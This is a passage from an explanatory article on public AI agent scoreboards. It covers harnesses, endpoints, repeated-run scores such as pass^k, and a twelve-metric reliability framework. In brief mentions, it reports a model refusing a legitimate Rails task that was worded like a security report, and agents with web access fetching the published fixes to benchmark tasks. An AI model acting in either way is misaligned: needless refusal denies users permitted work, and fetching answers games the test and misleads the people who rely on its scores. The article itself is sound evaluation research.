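# Public agent scoreboards: what running the same task across many language models shows about reliability on long tasks

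## What an agent scoreboard is and how a run is made

An agent scoreboard is a public table that compares AI systems by the work they deliver. Its operators write one or more tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web application or laying out a circuit board, and give the same text to systems built on different language models. They then grade the work and publish the results, usually as a ranking. Some tasks can take hours. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench, a scoreboard for command-line tasks, set a flat limit of eight hours per attempt. Readers use these tables to choose a model. Many also have a separate question, whether the system will reliably finish a long job unsupervised.

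A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself, so it works inside a *harness*, software that feeds it information, carries out the actions specified in its output and keeps the work going until some stopping point. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The model and harness together make an *agent*, though many writers call the harness alone the agent. A scoreboard tests the combination, even where its table lists only model names. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* therefore gives each combination its own row. At its launch, the top three rows all used the same model but had different success rates. The harness usually reaches the model through an *endpoint*, a hosted service that may belong to the model's developer or to another company.

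The *statement of work* is the written description of the task, including what to deliver, which inputs to use, and which rules and limits apply. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task by one agent. The *run record* is the saved account of that attempt, including the model's outputs, the commands it issued and the files it left. A *grader*, which may be a test program, another model or a person, judges what the run delivered and gives it a *score*, which is either pass or fail or a number on a scale. To produce the figure in the public table, someone has to combine the scores of many runs and decide how to treat the runs that crashed.

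### One run from start to finish

In a machine-learning task from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the agent must improve a program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent gets a working script that trains a predictor with XGBoost, a standard tool that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It also gets a second script that trains one version of the program and reports how well that version performs. The program uses eight facts about each flight: month, day of the month, day of the week, departure time, carrier, origin, destination and distance.

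The agent may train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and test its versions on another 100,000 from 2006, for which it can see the right answers. Its score is based on a further million flights from 2006 that it cannot access.

Under the written rules, the agent can change the training script in almost any way, such as by computing new input columns from the old ones, adjusting settings or changing when training stops. But the script must train on the training file and use the 2006 file only for evaluation. Any statistic the program relies on must come from the training data, not from the batch of flights it is predicting. The agent must also leave its best version in place at the end, because only the final version counts.

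The agent may run up to 40 counted experiments, each a single call to the second script lasting at most 120 seconds. All the Python programs it starts share a limit of 18,000 seconds of processor time, or five hours on a single core. The time the model spends generating text doesn't count toward that limit, so an agent can reason at length before touching the code without using any of it. The run takes place in a container with four processor cores and no network connection except to the model's endpoint.

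From there the run is a loop that proceeds without human intervention. The harness sends the model the task text and the tools it can use. The model answers with an action, such as a command to print the training script. The harness executes it, adds the output to a transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. After some steps like this, the model edits the script, runs one of its allotted experiments and chooses what to try next after seeing the result.

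When the agent stops, the researchers rerun its script on the hidden million flights, somewhere the agent cannot reach. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, the script the agent started from scores 0.7148, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers separately check the code for breaches of the data rules. They chose the task largely because scoring needs no human judge and each run is cheap to repeat.

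Even this careful statement of work contains a mistake. It describes the departure time as scheduled, but the field records when the flight actually left, which a forecaster could not know beforehand. Every agent got the same wrong description, so the agents can still be compared, but their scores don't measure how predictable flight delays are.

Other boards package their tasks in much the same way. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates the task, the agent and the computer it works on, so that any one can be replaced without changing the others. Each task is a small program that sets up a virtual machine in a fixed starting state and later scores the output between 0 and 1. The agent can read one folder of inputs and write to one folder of outputs, but it cannot see the folder that contains the correct answers. A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container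 to work in, tests and a reference solution that shows one valid approach, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

### Kinds of scoreboard

Boards differ mostly in how they divide their runs among tasks. Some spread them over many short tasks. ClawBench, for example, has two sets of everyday online tasks, 153 in the first and 130 in the second. Its grader first checks whether the agent's final web request went to the right place in the right form, and then a language model judges the contents. Anyone can submit results by running the evaluation program and proposing a new line for the public results file. That line holds totals, such as the number of tasks passed, so checking it requires the run records, which ClawBench calls traces and publishes for both sets.

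Agents' Last Exam has fewer and much longer tasks. More than 250 professionals contributed to it, and most of the tasks are projects that had taken them days or weeks, such as machining instructions, financial workbooks and 3D models. Sun and colleagues had collected 1,490 task instances by mid-2026 and released 150 of them, holding the rest back so that developers could not train on them. They capped each run at five hours. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows the current board, which covers 122 public tasks. Two Berkeley-based organisations, UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation, lead the benchmark, and Snorkel AI helps fund it. The board includes submissions that use harnesses from several model developers.

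The task texts and input files for Agents' Last Exam are open to everyone, but the correct answers are available only after manual approval, according to its *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*. None of the three published datasets contains run records.

Terminal-Bench is between these two in length. Its tasks all start from a command line, but the deliverables it lists include database snapshots, formal proofs, CAD files and music scores. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and version 4.0 dropped eight. The project's team builds the tasks with over a hundred outside contributors. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute pay for the leaderboard runs, so some of the companies on the board help to fund it.

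Who runs the evaluations has changed between versions of Terminal-Bench. Outside teams submitted their own results to version 2.0, and some cheated, including one that had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* then required a run record for every passing run. For the later 2.1 board, Terminal-Bench states that a team member ran the evaluations and verified the results. Anyone can still run the current version themselves, and the suggested command makes five attempts per task. Terminal-Bench keeps uploaded results private unless the uploader shares them. Outsiders have also analysed public result files independently. For example, simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, loaded 10,947 results from 27 submissions into a database and analysed them.

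The flight-delay study belongs to a fourth kind, which devotes all its runs to one task or a handful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 584 runs themselves, including 52 for each of several agents under identical settings, which is enough to show how much one agent varies from run to run. They published the task rules, a line of data for every run and, for the larger part of the study, every version of the program that each agent delivered. They did not publish the full logs, which total 43 gigabytes.

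### A board with its runs in the open

Agents on Rails comes closest to publishing everything. It tests agents on Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building web applications. According to Ruby on Rails (2026), the software firm Evil Martians designed the tasks, built the harness and made the runs. In the first round, described in *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), eight models attempted each of 21 small tasks in an existing application three times. The 504 runs cost $491 in total. Each task description reads like an ordinary bug report, security finding or feature request, and hidden tests determine whether a run passes.

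The task texts and raw runs are public, and the harness, called lemans, has been public since late August 2026. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gives a command that takes a model name, a choice of tasks and a number of attempts, and produces a folder for each run with the agent's code changes, the session log, the test results and the score. Readers can therefore check the old runs or make new ones on the same tasks, though the new runs won't exactly match the old ones because a model can take a different path each time.

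The board now also includes feature tickets in a second application and multi-step work in new and existing applications, according to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*. The same page promotes Rails as a good framework for AI agents, so its publisher has an interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in which model wins. For the original 21 tasks, Ruby on Rails (2026) warned that three attempts per task is a small number and that the scores have about five points of noise in either direction.

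### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is whether it does the task every time. A small demonstration that Dementyev and colleagues include with lemans shows the difference. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of two tasks. It solved one task in all three runs and the other in two of three. It therefore succeeded in 83% of runs, solved 100% of the tasks at least once, and solved 50% of them every time. The last figure should matter most to someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it.

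An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Suppose two agents each score 50% on ten tasks. One always solves the same five and never the others, while the other has an even chance on every task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't predict which ones the second will solve. The opening Agents on Rails round had a result close to the first pattern. Claude Fable 5 failed one task in all three runs because the text was worded like a security report and the model refused the task. Kryukov and Petrov put its score at about 95% without that task. The failures were repeatable, but they reveal little about whether the model could have done the work.

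Some boards report accuracy and consistency separately. HAL, a Princeton project that *About HAL* presents as a third-party platform for comparing agents, has pages with accuracy in one column and consistency in others. The top-ranked agent in *Consistency on GAIA*, which covers a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, has only 34.7% accuracy. Its repeated runs agree with one another, whether they succeed or fail, as much as those of an agent with 71.5% accuracy. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a customer-service test, agents with accuracies of 80.8% and 32.1% have the same overall consistency score. Consistency alone is therefore not a reason to prefer an agent, since an agent can fail consistently. CAR-bench instead ranks agents by the share of tasks they solve in all three runs and shows the ordinary success rate alongside.

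Most tables have a single headline percentage, which is easy to read in two ways. "Solves 46% of the tasks" can sound like a description of what the agent can do or like its odds of success on the next job. Selective listing can also make the percentage misleading. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, lists only the best-performing harness for each model, so a reader who uses the same model in another harness may get weaker results.

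Long tasks make the problem worse because repeating them is expensive. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of one frontier run at $3 to $10, and they repeated runs for only some of their agents. On the current Agents' Last Exam board, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, or 56 of 122 tasks. Every other pass rate on the board also equals a whole number of tasks, which is what a single run per task would produce. The pass rate would be the same whether a second run passed the same 56 tasks or a quite different 56.

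## What is held fixed when models are compared

A difference in score can be attributed to the model only if nothing else changed. On an agent scoreboard, many other things can change: the task text, the harness and its tools, how much the model reasons before it acts, the limits on time and money, the endpoint, and the exact version of the model behind it. Few comparisons have kept even the harness the same. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results for a list of recent models on nine benchmarks (published task sets with their own graders). They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models in the same harness.

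### HAL's common interface

Kapoor and colleagues describe HAL, the Princeton board that reports consistency alongside accuracy. HAL runs its evaluations with a program that requires an agent to provide only one Python function, `run`, which takes a task's data and returns answers. The program starts an isolated machine, copies in the task files, calls the function, logs each model call and its price, stops the run if it reaches a time limit, and passes the answer to the benchmark's grader. The paper also calls this outer program a harness, and uses "scaffold" for the software around the model.

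Before HAL, setting up a benchmark could take a person a week. Many agents had support for particular models hard-coded, and companies' endpoints required the same setting in different formats. HAL sends its model calls through a translation library, LiteLLM, so a researcher can swap the model without changing the harness.

With this set-up, the team made 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or just under $2 each. The models, among them GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models. The team never ran Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and they could afford only one run of most combinations.

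### Task text, tools and settings

Giving every agent the same task text is easy, but agents can respond to it differently. AssistantBench, one of HAL's web benchmarks, tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Opus 4.1, followed this so literally that they withheld correct answers they had already found. The benchmark also asks for a blank when the agent can't find the answer, while the harness asked for an answer plus a marker set to "false". Some models responded by explaining why they were abstaining, and the explanation was submitted as their answer. Part of any score gap on this benchmark therefore reflects how models handle awkward instructions.

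Removing a tool can make little difference to a strong model's results on coding tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with fixes graded by hidden tests. They used the 45 tasks that annotators had rated at more than an hour of work. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command shell left the result within one task of the normal runs. Network access mattered more, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

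The reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher setting with a lower one in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Since these were mostly single runs, some of the reversals are probably chance. The labels also mean different things across companies, which is harder to fix. LiteLLM translates "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish how many its own "high" allows. When a table lists two models at "high", one may have been allowed far more reasoning than the other.

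The effect of the reasoning setting can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for a small Qwen model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, but rose 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and in OpenCode, an open-source product. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because, with 45 tasks, 11 points is only five tasks.

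Sometimes the effort setting differs between the runs being compared without being highlighted. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored 39.0% in the Codex harness and 32.5% in Qwen Code. But Codex ran at high effort and Qwen Code at medium, so the scores can't show how much of the gap is due to the harness.

Limits are the hardest setting to equalise because the same limit affects harnesses differently. With one DeepSeek model, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps per task and Claude Code 104, so a cap on steps would constrain mini-SWE-agent first. A limit can also have little effect on the results. With one Qwen model, Liu and Han first gave OpenCode 96 minutes per task, while Claude Code had up to ten hours. Twelve OpenCode runs hit the limit. When they raised the limit to ten hours, no runs hit it, but OpenCode passed only 32 of 89 attempts, up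 from 31.

A less obvious cap, on the length of a single model response, did seem to matter. When a response hit this cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set of 447 easier tasks, 34 OpenCode runs ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher cap, passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146, though this gain could still be due to chance.

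### The endpoint and the model version

A model's name on a scoreboard refers to an endpoint, and the model behind it can change. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer version on the day it was released and kept the old name. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluations from before and after the switch appear to test the same model but are not comparable. They also found that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosting companies, could by default send one call to a copy of the model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next to an 8-bit copy. Coarser storage makes a model cheaper to serve but can change its answers, so a single run might have mixed two slightly different models.

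Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and averaged four passes for each. Scores differed between hosts for every model tested. Many of the causes were unrelated to the model's ability. Hosts refused requests under load, cut answers short or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so one model performed the same at low, medium and high. New models were affected most, which is a problem for scoreboards because their operators want results in the first days after a release.

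A GPQA question needs only one answer, but an agent on a long task may call its endpoint hundreds of times, and any call can fail. If the harness doesn't retry a refused request, the run can end unnoticed and the grader marks it as an ordinary failure. Kapoor and colleagues list this among the problems they encountered. It lowers the score of whichever model had the busiest endpoint that day.

Researchers can remove most of the uncertainty about which build of an open model is running by hosting it themselves, as Liu and Han did with two Qwen models. They can't host closed models. In their flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but the hosting company still chose which build ran. In such cases, the best researchers can do is record dates and endpoints and run the models they are comparing close together in time.

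### How far the harness moves a score

The most striking case is in HAL's own tables. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper and asks it to install everything, rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. HAL's best score with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 42.2%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a harness built on Claude Code, and the same model scored 77.8%. The runs that scored 42.2% cost at least $153, while Carlini's cost $87. The table in *CORE-Bench Hard* allows the same comparison for three other Claude models.

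| Model | Best run in HAL's earlier harnesses | Run in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.1 leads in the first column and comes last in the second. These are single runs, so luck may explain the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points. HAL's team checked the grading of the Opus 4.5 run by hand and corrected several errors, which raised the score to 95.5%. Nearly 18 points of that score therefore come from corrected grading rather than from Claude Code, and the table shows no such correction for any other row. HAL's *Insights* page records that the team announced on 3 December 2025 that CORE-Bench was solved, although a week earlier Opus 4.5 had scored below 50% in the team's own harness.

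That comparison replaced the whole harness, so it can't show which part helped. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed much less, comparing two configurations of one harness with the same Qwen model on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The plain configuration gave the model its full transcript and ended the run when the transcript filled the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The other shortened older tool outputs as the window filled, told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command, and prevented a few predictable command errors. With a small window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt, complete solutions rose from 43 with the plain configuration to 72 with the other.

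The same package also helped three other models without retuning. But with a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations had similar results, so the large effect is limited to work that outgrows the window. A short bug fix rarely does that in a modern model, but a job lasting many hours perhaps often does.

Studies that test many models in many harnesses usually find smaller gaps. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once per task, with partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Six of the seven harnesses scored highest with at least one model. HarnessTax, by Pan and colleagues, ran seven models in three harnesses, with three attempts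 per task, on samples of 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. According to a summary by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the choice of harness affected cost far more than success.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, but even an unchanged agent scores differently from one run to the next. Liu and Han compared this variation with the effect of switching the harness or the model. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran many of the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another.

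Some pairings of harness and model did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, and the cap on response length seems to have hurt its score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A reported gain from a harness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

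The flight-delay study supports this with many more runs of each combination. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched three harnesses from a small GLM model to a larger one. The larger model raised the score by 0.0152 in a harness called Pi, more than twice the gains of 0.0067 and 0.0055 in the other two. Pi's advantage was no longer clear when they scored the same programs on flights from a later year.

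Some researchers argue that the harness matters at least as much as the model. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the two on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness often matters more on long tasks when frontier models of similar ability are compared. Results from Agents' Last Exam suggest that the model matters more. Liu and Han report that scores there spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

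Much of this disagreement probably comes from which models and harnesses each study included. Including some weak models makes the choice of model look important, while one badly connected harness does the same for the choice of harness. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to its benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Even if the claim in *Stop Comparing* doesn't hold in general, harness differences can change the ranking at the top of a scoreboard, where the models are close. At its launch, Terminal-Bench 3.0 had GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. Any of the ordinary harness gaps above would be enough to reverse that order.

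### Cost beside accuracy

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost, so HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents that give the best accuracy at each budget. The most expensive model was among them on only one of the nine benchmarks. The harness can affect cost even more. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points across harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi, at similar success rates.

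These multiples don't hold for every model either. Liu and Han found that the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed in cost by under 10% with Claude Opus 5.5, and by three to four times with GLM-5.3-Flash. Costs differ partly because a harness resends its standing instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step. These come to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a light harness can lose its advantage if the model takes more steps in it, because each step also resends the growing transcript.

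All this resending makes the *prompt cache* important, because it lets an endpoint store text it has already processed and charge much less to read it again. In one part of the flight-delay study, the same job on the same DeepSeek model cost $0.08 a run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices. The endpoint served at least 97% of Pi's input from its cache, but at most 11% of Claude Code's. If Claude Code had received the same share from the cache as Pi, it would have cost about $0.20 a run. Claude Code's cache worked normally with the next version of the DeepSeek model on the same endpoint. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* describes a similar problem, in which open models look far more expensive in Claude Code because few of their requests hit the cache.

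A reported dollar cost therefore depends on the model, the harness, the endpoint and the date. HAL's CORE-Bench costs don't account for cache discounts, and prices change over time. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. If a scoreboard publishes cached and uncached token counts separately, readers can recalculate the cost at their own prices.

### One common harness or each model's own

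Since the harness can't be removed, a scoreboard's operators can either run every model in the same harness or run each model in the product its developer sells. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the frontier can do.

Running every model in a common harness shows which does better under the same conditions. If the endpoint and settings are also fixed, a repeatable difference can only come from the model. Outsiders can run an open, frozen harness themselves, and a new model can be added without anyone tuning the set-up in its favour, which Epoch AI names as the risk of customising. A simple harness need not hold a strong model back. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 of 45 in mini-SWE-agent and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs of Claude Code.

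Using the same harness for every model can still favour some models over others. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so choosing either as the standard would have favoured one company. HAL's general-purpose harness, meant to suit every task, scored lower than a specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. An older harness can also badly understate a newer model's ability, as in the CORE-Bench episode.

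Running each model in its developer's harness shows what a buyer can get from each company today. Most people will use the product, not the model in a research harness, and the developer has every reason to make the model and harness work well together. A good fit can raise scores considerably. When *EverydayBench* ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in four harnesses, the model passed 32.5% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 22.1% in Goose, the next best. On this view, a common harness penalises a model by testing it in an unfamiliar harness that no customer would choose.

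But the developer's harness is not always the best. On Yao and colleagues' 274 general tasks, Codex came fifth or sixth of seven with each of the three GPT-5.6 models, though it came first or second with all three on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images or other non-text material. DeepSeek's own harness passed 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, no better than the general-purpose harnesses. Developers' harnesses also change quickly, which makes old results hard to reproduce, and some models have to be run in a rival's harness. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 chart, for example, shows GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, at 5.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Comparing that with Fable 5's score in Claude Code holds the harness fixed, but Fable 5 is then running in its own developer's harness and GLM 5.2 is not.

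A common harness seems better for comparing models like for like, provided the scoreboard runs all the models in more than one harness and shows whether their ranking stays the same.

 

Yao and colleagues also tested how much results improve when each model gets its own harness. They picked a harness for each model on one set of tasks and checked the choice on another. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points over the best shared harness and left the average score almost unchanged. The test was possible because they ran every model in every harness, which took 20,454 runs with no repeats. With about the same number of runs, they could have tested every model seven times on each task in a single harness.

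## Scores for repeated runs

Suppose again that two agents each score 50%, the first by always solving the same half of the tasks and the second by having an even chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task four times, the first solves half of the tasks on all four attempts, while the second has only a 6.25% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of solving any given task on all four.

Three scores summarize repeated runs of the same tasks. *pass@1* is the average chance that a single run succeeds, and most scoreboards publish some estimate of it. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. *pass^k*, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent has a chance $p$ of solving a task and its runs are independent, then pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. The score for a whole board is the average over its tasks.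 With k = 4, an agent that solves the same half of the tasks on every run and never solves the others scores 50% on all three measures. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task also scores 50% on pass@1, but it scores 93.75% on pass@4 and 6.25% on pass^4.

pass@k is the older of the two repeated-run scores. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace its usual estimator to a 2021 paper on code-writing models. The score suits work where tests can pick out the one good attempt and the failed attempts do no harm.

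Customer service is different because the agent gets only one attempt with each customer, and a wrong refund has real consequences. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work, which is the chance that an agent solves the same task in all k runs. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and the grader checks the final state of the shop's or airline's database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

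An agent with an average success rate of $a$ has a pass^k between $a^k$ and $a$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the lower limit, which pass^k equals when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. It equals the upper limit when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The two agents at the start of this section are these two extremes. A board's headline percentage is therefore not enough to work out pass^k. Calculating it requires running each task repeatedly, computing pass^k for each task, and then averaging across tasks.

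### Estimating the scores from a few runs

The true chance $p$ is unknown, so an operator has to estimate these scores from the runs it has. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@k:}\quad 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum k:}\quad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formulas look at every possible group of k runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

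For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k = 2, the five runs make ten pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. At least one run succeeded in nine of them, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring the observed success rate overestimates pass^2 on average. Here, squaring would give 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so a success can be paired with itself and count as two. If the true chance of success is one half, pass^2 is 0.25, but the squared rate averages 0.30 over many sets of five runs.

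The standard formulas are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. An agent that succeeds in two of five runs gets an estimated pass^3 of zero, even though it could succeed three times in a row. Estimates of pass@k have a similar problem. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when there are few runs, and they propose a Bayesian method instead.

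### One agent, three runs

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent gets a written brief and several data files, and has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan. A hidden grader rejects plans that break a hard rule and passes valid plans only if their quality is above a threshold. The team ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code three times on every task.

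| Tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32) | 39.6% | 56.3% (18 tasks) | 21.9% (7 tasks) |
| Medium (41) | 28.5% | 43.9% (18 tasks) | 14.6% (6 tasks) |
| Hard (34) | 13.7% | 32.4% (11 tasks) | 2.9% (1 task) |

Of the 32 easy tasks, the agent solved seven in every run, eleven in some runs and fourteen in none. If it had had the same 39.6% chance of solving each task, its pass@3 would have been about 78% and its pass^3 about 6%. Its actual results were between that extreme and the opposite one, in which it would have solved each task either every time or never.

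Success on the hard tasks looks more like luck. If the agent had a 13.7% chance of solving each hard task, its pass@3 would be about 36%, close to the 32.4% that Li and colleagues measured. It solved about a third of the hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. These numbers are small, and the three runs may also be more alike than three fresh ones would be, because two came from the same batch and Li and colleagues chose the third for being closest to the results in their main table.

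The three scores can also respond differently when a model improves. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful runs. They used Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 tasks from five areas of business. The trained model had a higher pass@1 in every area, rising from 48% to 62% in banking support, for example. Its pass^k was also higher, but its pass@5 was not detectably better, and by pass@20 the two versions were almost level. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but to have helped it solve few new ones.

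*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that even pass^k is an average over tasks, so it can hide declines on individual tasks. In the Thinkingbox comparison, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Some of those changes were due to chance, but a user whose work resembles the 126 tasks would want to know about the declines.

### Twelve measures of reliability

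An agent can also be unreliable in ways that pass^k doesn't measure. It may fail when someone rewords the request, claim to be sure of a wrong answer, or delete a database when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure these problems too in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference.

Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for agents, because there is no agreed definition of a failure and no fixed mix of tasks or operating conditions. They instead derived twelve metrics from four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

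| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | $(2\hat p-1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | How similar two runs are in the share of each type of action |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the relative variation in cost, time and calls |
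| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
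| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is confidence and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If it reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so the team uses it alone as the score for predictability.

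The consistency score averages outcomes, actions (the mean of the two action metrics) and resources. The robustness score averages its three ratios. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

That average excludes safety because many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster. Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity. This score can still look reassuringly high. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, scores 0.97.

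### How the Princeton team tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors.

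Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied because small numerical differences on a busy server can change a model's output.

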